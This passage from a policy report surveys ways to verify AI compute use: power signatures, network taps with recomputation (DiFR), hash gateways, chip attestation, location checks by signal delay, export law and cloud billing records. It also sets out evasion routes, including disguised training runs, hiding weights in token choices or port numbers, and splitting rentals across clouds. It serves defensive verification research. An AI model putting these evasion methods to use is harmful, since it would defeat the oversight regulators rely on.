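A ready-made detector would not need recordings from each site, but it may not transfer well. Kimpson trained two classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to the new data. The first classifier missed one of the disguised runs completely. The second caught that run but flagged all permitted prompt reading as training. The two experiments used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain part of the problem. A company that sold one detector for many data centres would still have to test it at each site.

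### Between one chip and a whole building

None of the three studies put an independent power sensor on a cluster of chips. The H200 study used one on a single chip running a small model. The building-level study used simulated power, and the study of hidden computation relied on the A100's own energy counter.

A single chip is a poor substitute for a cluster because it has no other chips to wait for. On one A100, the rhythm of training changed the power by only about 0.4%. Power converters, cooling equipment and other customers' jobs also sit between the chips and a building's main supply, and any of them could weaken or mimic the signal. The simulated inference power most needs checking, because the team built that part of the model themselves and did not test it against real measurements. If real inference were more rhythmic than the simulation, the false-alarm rate would be wrong.

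Better data exist, but measurements from whole facilities are proprietary, so the engineers who developed the model of training power could not test it numerically. NLR, an American energy research laboratory, has published *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, which contains measurements of training and inference on its Kestrel supercomputer. The dataset has five or ten readings a second, which is frequent enough for the tracker, and covers jobs on different numbers of machines. However, its profiles of whole facilities also come from a model.

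Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a real multi-chip training run but do not yet have the hardware. The sensor for such a test is simple, so the main obstacle is access to a cluster. An AI company, a cloud company, or a government that owns a supercomputer could lend one.

### Who paid and whose hardware it was

All three papers acknowledge support from MATS, a research training programme, and its unnamed funders. None mentions a government grant, although the lead author works at the University of Melbourne, a public university. MATS also recruits researchers to work with Gabriel Kulp, a former fellow at the policy institute RAND and co-author of the earlier study of single chips. The field is small, and Kulp and Baker, who worked on two of the power studies, also helped propose the six layers of verification for international agreements.

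| Study | Hardware | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a building's power | Simulation, plus an A100 to measure the cost of hiding | Full description of the model and detector; the paper mentions a code repository but does not link to it |
| Limit on hidden computation | A100s, the main one on a shared cluster where the team could not fix the clock speed | Formula and measurement records, but not the model data behind one experiment |
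| Declared work on one chip | H200 and current sensors from Amodo | Recordings and analysis code |

Amodo, the verification hardware company, provided the chip and sensors for the last study through its Side Channel Cloud, which it describes as instrumented GPU infrastructure for AI security research. GPUs are the type of chip used for most AI training, and ordinary cloud customers cannot clamp a probe to the ones they rent. The team could not fix the chip's clock speed on the shared cluster that ran most of the A100 experiments, which left one of the main sources of uncertainty unmeasured.

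A company can therefore supply missing research equipment before any treaty creates a market for finished monitors. Amodo would also benefit if the sensors proved useful, which is a conflict of interest. Open recordings make this less of a concern, because other researchers can repeat the analysis without Amodo's help. But checking the measurements would require another chip with sensors that Amodo did not install.

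### Who should own the meter

Data centres already contain many power meters, so a verifier might not need to add its own. But these meters belong to parties with other interests, and most serve other purposes.

| Meter | Readings | Main risk of tampering | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity company's billing meter | Typically one total every 15 to 60 minutes | The company, or a government that controls it, could change the record | Total energy, without the rhythm of training |
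| The prover's own meters and chip sensors | About 1 to 10 a second on chips | The prover controls the equipment and software | Power and activity of each chip |
| Verifier's meter on a building or rack | At least 2 a second for the tracker | The prover controls the wiring and equipment behind the meter | Whether a large load has a rhythm like training |
| Verifier's probe on a chip | About 200,000 to 10 million a second | Each probe needs protection inside the prover's servers | Type of work, and possibly details of the model |

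A billing meter with 15-minute readings would average about 900 training iterations into one number. It could show a sudden, large rise in a site's power use, but not the reason for it, and it would miss any electricity the site generated itself. But the electricity company has its own financial reason to keep the readings accurate, which may be enough assurance for a domestic regulator, but not for a rival state.

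The prover's own sensors are already in place and provide the most detail, but their readings can be misleading even when no one has tampered with them. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reported anything from 80 to 200 watts for the same program, because on some chips it captures only part of the power use. Kimpson and colleagues found that a classifier using readings from inside the chip identified training with about 98% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% on the disguised workloads that were hardest to classify. A domestic regulator could still use these readings as a first check, but rival states would need protected sensors that do not yet exist.

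A meter owned by the verifier does not rely on the prover's software, but its location matters. Some data centres may install batteries to smooth out swings in power and protect the grid. A meter on the grid side of the batteries could then record an almost flat load even if nobody was trying to hide anything. The verifier would have to place its meter between the batteries and the chips, which would require access to the building and the right to inspect the wiring.

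The host would have reason to object to a very fast sensor. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which observers worked out the design of AI models from chips' power use and magnetic fields. A meter that takes only a few readings a second cannot record the fast changes that a probe on a chip picks up. The slower meter would still show when large runs started and stopped and roughly how long each iteration took, which a competitor might want to know.

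The tracker's modest requirements could therefore help in negotiations. The parties could agree on a meter that takes four readings a second and physically cannot take more. The host could certify a spare copy before the verifier sealed the other in place, much as the nuclear powers did with their test-site equipment. An ordinary instrument maker could build such a meter, but the verifier would still have to own it, or at least control its seals and data, because the detection results depend on the prover being unable to alter the readings.

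## Prototypes of network taps and recomputation

A verifier can use a power meter to tell that a building may be training a large model, but not to confirm what the chips computed. The verifier could learn more by recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster and then repeating some of the work that produced it. That data includes customers' messages and the developer's secrets, so the check has to work without the verifier reading it.

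### From cable to rerun

The scheme depends on two properties of a hash. Nobody can work backwards from it to the data, and nobody can find different data that would produce the same hash. A prover whose traffic has already been hashed therefore cannot change its account of that traffic later. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, and again in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026), describes a check that works roughly as follows:

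1. A tap copies the traffic on a cable, hashes it in short stretches and sends the timestamped hashes to the verifier. The data itself stays with the prover.
2. The prover stores the data behind each hash, along with the model, inputs, code and settings of the job that produced it.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The prover loads the matching records into a sealed machine room, where computers run the jobs again and compare the results with the hashes. Only the verdict leaves the room.

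*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example of how one hash can cover parts of several answers. Suppose the tap hashes 150 packets at a time, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). A model writes two answers, of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 go into the next hash. If the verifier picks the first hash, the prover has to produce both prompts and both answers.

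Taps are cheapest on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. Cankaya estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, compared with about 0.2–1.5% for taps on the optical cables between its chips. Chips exchange so much data that the inner taps would probably have to record only random samples. Some of the shortest links are copper, and because a copper signal cannot simply be split as light can, tapping them would require the makers of network switches or signal-boosting chips to change their products. An outside supplier could therefore equip the edge of a data centre alone, but would need the chip industry's help to tap links further inside.

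A network tap at the edge of a data center makes it hard to take out the results of a hidden training run, because the weights of a large model would show up as traffic that no declared job explains. The tap does not stop the run itself.

### How many jobs to check

If the prover has falsely declared 1% of its jobs and the verifier reruns 300 at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is

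0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

As with Shavit's chip inspections, *n* checks miss a false share *f* with probability (1 − f)^n. Cankaya's system overview gives the chance of catching at least one false job for several sample sizes:

| Jobs checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

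The formula does not depend on the total number of jobs, so 300 checks are as informative about a billion jobs as about a hundred thousand. But the checks limit what *share* of the work could be false, while laws set thresholds in absolute amounts of computation. For the cluster of 50,000 H100s in the first section, the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 6.4% of 90 days' work. If all jobs were the same size, about 45 checks would give a 95% chance of catching a lie that large. Colossus 2 can perform about 10^26 operations a day, so the threshold would be 0.11% of its work over the same period, and the verifier would need about 2,700 checks for the same chance.

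Real jobs differ enormously in size. A verifier that sampled them with equal probability would probably miss a huge training run declared as one job among millions of small ones, so it would have to sample jobs in proportion to the computing they used.

The arithmetic also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false job and never fails an honest one. If reruns exposed only 80% of false jobs, the chance of missing every false job in the 300-job example would rise from 5% to 9%. If one honest job in 1,000 failed to match its rerun, an honest prover would have at least one mismatch in 26% of its 300-job audits.

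A mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya's system overview says the parties must agree on a procedure for telling these apart but does not supply one. A commenter on the draft objected that a prover could keep its cheating within the normal rate of errors until the verifier learned to ignore such mismatches. This objection is serious, and it makes the accuracy of reruns as important as their number.

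### Why honest reruns differ

Chips round off the result of every calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the final result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. An AI chip may add numbers in a different order depending on its type, its software and how many users' requests it is handling at once.

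These differences are tiny, but a language model picks one token at a time, and a different choice early on can change everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far an answer departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have written. A language model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. The software usually adds some random noise *g*, multiplied by a setting called temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

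z = ℓ + T × g

The noise comes from a starting number, or seed. If the prover and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise, and only rounding should separate their totals. The verifier feeds in the prover's finished answer and, at each position, calculates

δ = z(verifier's choice) − z(prover's choice)

If the verifier and prover chose the same token, δ is zero. If the verifier's top token has a total of 12.40 and the prover's has 12.38, the gap of 0.02 could easily be rounding. If the prover's token had a total of 9.10, rounding would be unlikely to explain the gap of 3.30. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on trusted hardware. Because the verifier already has the whole answer, it can check every position in a single pass, which in practice is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again.

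In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a provider secretly compressing the model's weights to four bits each, a common way to save money. With 300 tokens, a sample from the compressed model looked more suspicious than an honest one in over 99.9% of comparisons. A variant that also compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens, but it cannot show whether the model wrote the text or merely processed it afterwards.

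Those figures measure how well the method separates two groups, not how often it raises false alarms. The method performed worse when the honest runs came from different kinds of chip. With one Qwen model running on both A100s and H200s, it still detected large changes but had trouble detecting a small change in temperature. It did much better when the prover and verifier both used H200s. An agreement that covered many types of chip would need honest recordings from each type, and the verifier would have to trust those recordings.

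DiFR is relatively advanced partly because it has ordinary customers. Companies that rent a model from a cloud provider want to know they are getting the model they pay for, and developers want to find faults in their own systems. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, and the others come from MATS, Harvard and the non-profit FAR.AI. The team released its code for use with vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

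Training has no comparable tool yet. Each training step depends on the weights left by the previous one, so a verifier cannot check a step in isolation unless the prover saved the weights just before it, as Shavit proposed. The same commenter on Cankaya's draft said that training software is also harder to make repeatable. Asked by another reader about training across several data centres, Cankaya suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that FAR.AI co-hosted in May, likewise lists the verification of training as a future direction. For now, recomputation could at best help to show that a site declared as inference-only runs only inference.

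### A gateway without a shared processor

A prover who supplied the tap could rig it to hash false data, and a verifier who supplied it could rig it to smuggle secrets out with the hashes. Nuclear negotiators had the same problem with their detectors. According to Cankaya's system overview, three decades of research have not produced electronics that both sides could trust, except for extremely simple chips. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is very hard to detect with an electron microscope.

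The June 2026 design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* avoids the need for such a chip. Each side relies on its own processors and watches what the other side's processors send out. It does this through optical splitters, passive parts that divide the light in a fibre so that both parties receive the same signal. The gateway stands between the cluster and the outside world and has four main parts besides the splitters:

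- A "warden" overwrites the parts of each packet in which the prover could hide a message and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
- Two random-number devices, one from each side, supply the values that the warden writes.
- A hash processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents.
- A timing device that the prover controls sends the hashes on, so that the hash processor cannot signal to the verifier by varying its timing or its light.

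The warden is necessary because ordinary network traffic leaves many small choices open, and a computer could use them to send hidden data. For example, a computer picks a port number when it opens a connection, and it could send one secret bit by choosing between 5000 and 5001. With some 28,000 ports to choose from, it could send almost 15 bits per connection.

Random port numbers would close this channel, but whoever picked them could use them as a code, so both sides contribute to the choice. The prover's device and the verifier's device each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. Neither side can control the result, and both can check through the splitters that the warden used it.

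The prover also needs protection against guessing. A verifier that received a hash of a single token could hash all 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and look for the match. One specialized chip could, by the paper's estimate, recover a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens from its hash within a month. The recommendation is therefore to include at least ten tokens in each hash, or to hash about 100 packets together.

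The sealed machine room follows the same principle. Each side brings its own computers, and a verdict leaves the room only if both sets produce the same one. The fast AI chips that repeat the work don't have to be trusted. In Cankaya's system overview, a small, simple controller gives them the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

The design removes the need to prove to two rivals that the same complex chip contains no hidden circuits, which is one of the hardest parts of the trust problem. Each side must still secure its own processors, examine the splitters and make sure that no other cable, radio signal or power line carries data out of the building. The design leaves this physical security to others, and it does not limit secret messages sent *into* the data centre.

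So far the gateway exists only as a design and a Python simulation, which processed about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. The paper argues that the components are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange in Frankfurt, for example, uses 60 similar devices to record trading traffic. But exchanges do not have to defend their taps against a hostile state that controls the building. The paper estimates that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

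### The secrets that fit into honest answers

The biggest remaining leak comes from the rounding differences that DiFR tolerates. Where two tokens are almost equally likely, a dishonest prover could choose between them to send a hidden message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* draws on an earlier study by Rinberg and colleagues to put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token, at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak

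0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits a second

That would be enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. If nobody checked the answers, each token could carry about 17 bits, and sending the same model would take about 20 minutes. Both figures assume that every chip is fully busy and that the prover controls every answer. But a developer that had secretly trained a model inside a monitored site could wait three days to get it out, or three months if the rate were a thirtieth as high.

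Perfectly repeatable calculations would close the gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published software that makes its V4 model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. Provers would also have to log details such as how many requests the chips handled together. Repeatable calculations also help developers find faults, so a company can make verification much easier for commercial reasons.

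*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* builds a similar system to limit how much information can leak. Its gateway records commitments to encrypted traffic, and the prover must show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well. The better the prediction, the less hidden information an output can carry.

Another option is to replace the machine room with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. They need no trusted hardware, but they are slow. With one existing system, proving a single pass through a fairly small model of 13 billion parameters takes about 803 seconds on one chip. According to Cankaya's system overview, 100 chips could still produce almost 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed, that would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of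 the day's requests broke the rules. Frontier models are much larger, so each proof would take more computation.

### The two pilots

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. It is also working on packet hashing, tap design and ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped. It has announced no results from the rack. It says it needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim.

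Amodo also publishes a progress report on the field, which Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes. The algorithms have advanced considerably, but almost everything else needed for a working system has not. Amodo grades the security of recomputation servers, the assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security as "not on track". When the report was written, attempts to break recomputation had not begun.

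Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs the second pilot. It has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a hired red team tries to defeat it. According to Amodo, a government funds the red team, which has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. Amodo does not name the government, report any findings, or say what an outsider would most want to know, such as whether the funder also buys Lucid's products, who can end the contract, and whether Lucid may see or delay a report before publication.

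The testbed may also be too small to answer some of the most important questions. Lucid Computing's *AI Infra Field Guide* describes a single cabinet with no guaranteed AI chips and none of the fast networking that joins chips for training, though the guide seems to describe the site before the H100 servers arrived. A few racks are enough to test whether a tap misses packets or whether an intruder can open its case, but not whether taps can keep up with the traffic of a frontier training run.

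### Private builders and public testers

In both pilots, small companies build the equipment. Researchers at universities, non-profits and MATS did much of the design work, and the only known public role is to pay for red-team attacks on the equipment. This division of work makes sense for a single government, because private builders tend to cut costs too far, as in Hart and colleagues' model, and a red team that doesn't answer to the builder can expose the damage. The red team has to stay independent when its findings are bad for the builder, and no published result has yet tested whether it will.

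In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the head of Amodo proposes a larger public role, urging the British government to join existing projects through its AI Security Institute before launching its own, and admits to "talking our own book". A government that began this way would learn quickly, but from the companies whose equipment it might later have to judge. It would need to own the test results and be free to give the equipment to competing attackers.

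The pilots also fit the prediction that demand from ordinary customers speeds up the development of some tools but not others. Recomputation for checking inference has commercial uses, public code and measured performance. The gateway, which few would buy without an agreement between rivals, has only been simulated.

No rival state is known to have examined any of this equipment. A red team paid by one government can assure that government, but not its rivals. A joint examination would be easier to arrange for the gateway design than it was for nuclear detectors, because the two sides do not need to approve the same processor. A Chinese laboratory could build its own hash processor from the published design and connect it to the same splitters as a British one. Each team could then try to cheat the other while both checked whether the hashes still matched, which would test the design's central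 claim in a way that neither pilot has.

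## Tools already on the market: chip attestation, location checks and cloud records

Network taps are still prototypes, but companies already offer several tools that a verifier could use. AI chips can produce signed reports about their own software, Nvidia can estimate which country a chip is in, and cloud companies keep records of who rented which chips. Most of these tools began as products for ordinary customers.

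### How attestation works

A company that rents a chip in someone else's building wants to know that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. Attestation provides this assurance with a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the chip. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to forge one. A typical check has five steps:

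1. During manufacture, the chip maker puts a private key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The party checking the chip sends it a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
3. The chip measures its software by computing a hash of its firmware and settings.
4. It signs the measurement and the random number with its private key.
5. The checker verifies the signature, traces the certificate back to the chip maker, and compares the measurement with the values the maker has published for approved software.

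Nvidia checks the signed measurements itself in Fleet Intelligence, its free service for monitoring data-centre chips. Nvidia says a program on the customer's server collects the measurements and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request.

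Everyone who relies on the result must therefore trust the manufacturer, Nvidia, which decides which keys are genuine, which software is acceptable and, in this service, whether a chip has passed. If Nvidia certified a key that was in an ordinary computer, that computer could pass as an AI chip. If it approved firmware with a hidden function, every chip running that firmware would pass. Intel has its own attestation service, which can check Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. This protects a customer against a false pass from Nvidia's service, but Intel's service still depends on keys that Nvidia put in the chips.

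A pass confirms the chip's identity and software but not how many operations the chip has performed, which a regulator of AI training would also want to know. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would use up part of a licensed allowance as the chip worked. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but nobody has built a working prototype.

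### Good enough for a regulator, but not for a rival

Confidential computing adds a protected area of memory that the machine's operator cannot read. A developer can load a model into it, and a regulator can load a test. Attestation shows both of them which program is running, and only the agreed result leaves the protected area.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that existing tools are probably enough to begin with. Outside evaluators can usually only ask a model questions and read its answers. With confidential computing, a developer could let them run an agreed program on its training data or weights without handing over either. The regulator's test can stay secret too, which matters if it contains dangerous knowledge about biological weapons or if the developer could train its model to pass. Harack cites a joint demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute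 and Anthropic as evidence that the approach already works.

Harack does not think the same tools would be safe for state secrets. Companies designed confidential computing for commercial use, and Harack would not count on current versions surviving a determined attack by the United States or China. Researchers have published physical attacks that extract secrets from this kind of hardware. For agreements between great powers, Harack would have the prover's hardware record cryptographic commitments, which both sides would later check in a neutral data centre.

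This is one researcher's judgement, not the result of a security test, but a broader survey supports it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to govern the use of finished models. Fifteen used technology that companies already run commercially, but none was rated adequate against a capable state that operated the model itself. These products guard against dishonest staff and other customers but not against the data centre's owner, as expected from the economic argument. This gap is less serious for a domestic regulator, which can send inspectors to the data centre and prosecute anyone who opens the chips.

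### Measuring distance by delay

Attestation can also help to show where a chip is. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the chip is within 150 kilometres. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre than in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to about 100 kilometres. A verifier that suspects cheating should use the larger figure, because radio signals travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

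The prover can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never closer. Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that is supposedly just across the border in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal would take at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back, or 26 through fibre. If the Malaysian chip needs 10 milliseconds to sign its reply and the signal's round trip takes 1, the landmark can place the chip only within 1,650 kilometres, which is imprecise but still rules out Shenzhen.

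The method needs landmarks in the right places. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so even a 1-millisecond reply to a landmark there would not prove that a chip was in Vietnam. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from a computer near the landmark. Or a smuggler could disconnect the chip, and the missing replies would show that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone.

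Nvidia's own location check is less precise. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the software estimates a chip's location from its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. According to Wccftech, it indicates the country. That is enough for many export rules. However, Nvidia's technical description of Fleet Intelligence explains the attestation in detail but not the location check, so outsiders have little basis for judging how easily a smuggler could fool it.

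### From optional software to a legal duty

Nvidia first presented the software as an optional way for customers to keep their chips running. It tracks temperature, power use and faults, so an honest data-centre operator has a reason to install it even if nobody is worried about smuggling. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported its general release in May.

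Participation then became less voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips, about as many H100s as a 100-megawatt site could hold. Nvidia will use the software to confirm the identity and location of chips during US government inspections, but it has not said what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

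Nvidia made this change under heavy pressure from Congress. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed the length of the supply chain, in which the smuggler might be a customer of a customer's customer. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia had put the Singapore-based company Megaspeed on a no-sale list after it had trouble inspecting some shipments, though Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

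The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

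The later text is more flexible. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the version that the bill's House sponsor offered in June, allows the department a year to issue its final rule and lets it choose among several mechanisms:

- Inspectors can visit the buyer's data centre periodically to count the chips.
- An American company that keeps continuous control of its chips abroad can certify that all of them are accounted for.
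- A landmark server can check a chip's location by timing its replies.

The department could also keep a register of exported chips that lists their locations and users, and require companies to report any chip whose location they could not confirm. The bill does not require physical changes to chips, and its rules would not apply to chips inside the United States.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the "periodic" visits under the inspection option need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording supports the objection. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules.

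The bill is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chair whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If Congress passes the package in December and keeps the one-year deadline, the final rule would be due by December 2027.

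The dispute over whether tracking was possible shows how much a government depends on the chip maker for information. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster is not neutral, since he wants the bill to pass. But eight months after the association's warning, Nvidia was ready to make its own software mandatory. A government without chip engineers would have struggled to tell whether the objection was technical or commercial.

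### The Chinese summons

In July 2025, China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning about possible back doors in its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* linked the summons to concerns about verification functions. The Chip Security Act had been introduced two months earlier, and Nvidia had not yet announced its location software. The regulator was therefore reacting to what American law might require Nvidia to build.

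Nvidia's later design addresses some of these concerns. Customers install the monitoring program themselves and can read its source code. Nvidia says the program cannot change a machine's settings and contains no kill switch. But only the monitoring program's code is public, so a Chinese host would still have to trust the firmware inside the chip. The host also could not control what Nvidia or the US government inferred from the data.

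The bill's text would not reassure Beijing much either. It includes a statement that nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, but that statement does not forbid one. The department would also have to study stronger mechanisms each year, including ways to prevent unauthorized use, and could require them later. A foreign buyer who accepted today's software would also have to worry about future updates. Nuclear inspectors and hosts could run tests on identical sets of equipment, but such tests would offer little protection here because one side could keep changing the equipment by remote update.

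The summons does not prove that China would reject every American-made tool. The US mechanisms are meant to keep advanced chips out of China, so China gains nothing by accepting them, whereas a treaty would offer it something in return. Beijing may also have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. A year later, it objected to the wider package of chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, over trade as well as espionage, calling the package a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

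Even so, an agreement between the United States and China could not simply adopt the American system, which would track chips in China but not in the United States and would leave out chips made by Huawei. If China used Nvidia's attestation to check American developers, it would be relying on one American company to vouch for others. Each side would need a way to check the other's chips without relying on their maker, which is one reason researchers have proposed gateways in which each side uses its own processors.

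### G42's offer to Washington

The United Arab Emirates has reacted differently from China because it wants permission to buy more American chips. In February 2026, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced an "assurance framework" for the advanced American chips in its data centres. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a House committee that G42 would use cryptographic tracking, check the identity of end users and give American policymakers a shared view of its clusters (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

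In this arrangement, G42 is the prover. It builds and runs the tool, and a foreign government, the US, reads the results. G42 could in theory leave a cluster out of the shared view. But the US knows how many chips it has licensed for export to G42, so it can check that number against what G42 reports and refuse the next licence if the two don't match. This gives G42 a strong reason to report honestly while it needs more chips, though that reason weakens once it has enough.

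G42 said only that it intended to develop and implement the framework, and Helberg called it a voluntary pilot for a potential model, so neither claimed that it already worked. Helberg's promise of "total transparency" would be credible only if someone independent of G42 had tested the system.

The same bargain appeals to smaller companies. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval to buy chips. Companies that depend on American exports will accept American monitoring because they want the chips, so their acceptance doesn't show that they trust the tool.

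### What cloud companies already record

A remote customer can use a chip for forbidden work even when the chip is where its licence requires it to be. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train AI models, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A location check would not detect this, but the data centre's records could show who rented the chips and for how long.

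Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. They also record how the chips are connected, their power use and how much data they send, as Ansari notes. Chip-hours convert directly into an estimate of compute, since each one is 3,600 seconds of a chip's work. For an H100 at 40% utilization, one chip-hour is worth

3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP

California's threshold of 10^26 operations therefore corresponds to about 69 million chip-hours, and the European threshold of 10^25 to about 6.9 million. At 25% utilization, California's figure rises to 111 million.

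A cloud company that does not know the utilization can calculate a safe limit by assuming that the chips always ran at full speed. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take 27.8 million chip-hours, so a customer that used fewer could not have crossed the threshold on those chips unless it used a faster number format. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, which lowers the safe limit to 13.9 million chip-hours.

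Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that would use these numbers without opening customers' files. A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the threshold. But a customer could rent 10 million chip-hours from each of seven providers. At 40% utilization, the combined rentals would perform 10^26 operations, but no single provider's share would be large enough to trigger a warning, even under the stricter 8-bit limit.

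Splitting one training run among seven clouds would be slow and difficult, but California's threshold also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which a developer could more easily do on another cloud. Someone would have to combine different providers' records, and competitors have little reason to share them. A regulator could combine the records itself or require the companies to send them to a neutral body.

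Billing records do not show whether a job was training or inference. Software trained on records from an MIT supercomputer identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested this method on jobs that customers try to disguise. False alarms would also be as much of a problem as they are with power meters. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, and the software classified both training runs and other jobs correctly 95% of the time, only 16% of its alarms would be correct.

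### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Ansari's *Beyond Training* summarizes a 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues to give cloud companies four roles in regulation: protecting AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. The first two are close to what these companies already do. Verification and enforcement would put them in a harder position, because a company that reports or cuts off a large customer loses the income. Some cloud companies also develop their own AI models or have invested in their customers. The largest training runs may take place outside cloud companies' data centres, because some developers own theirs.

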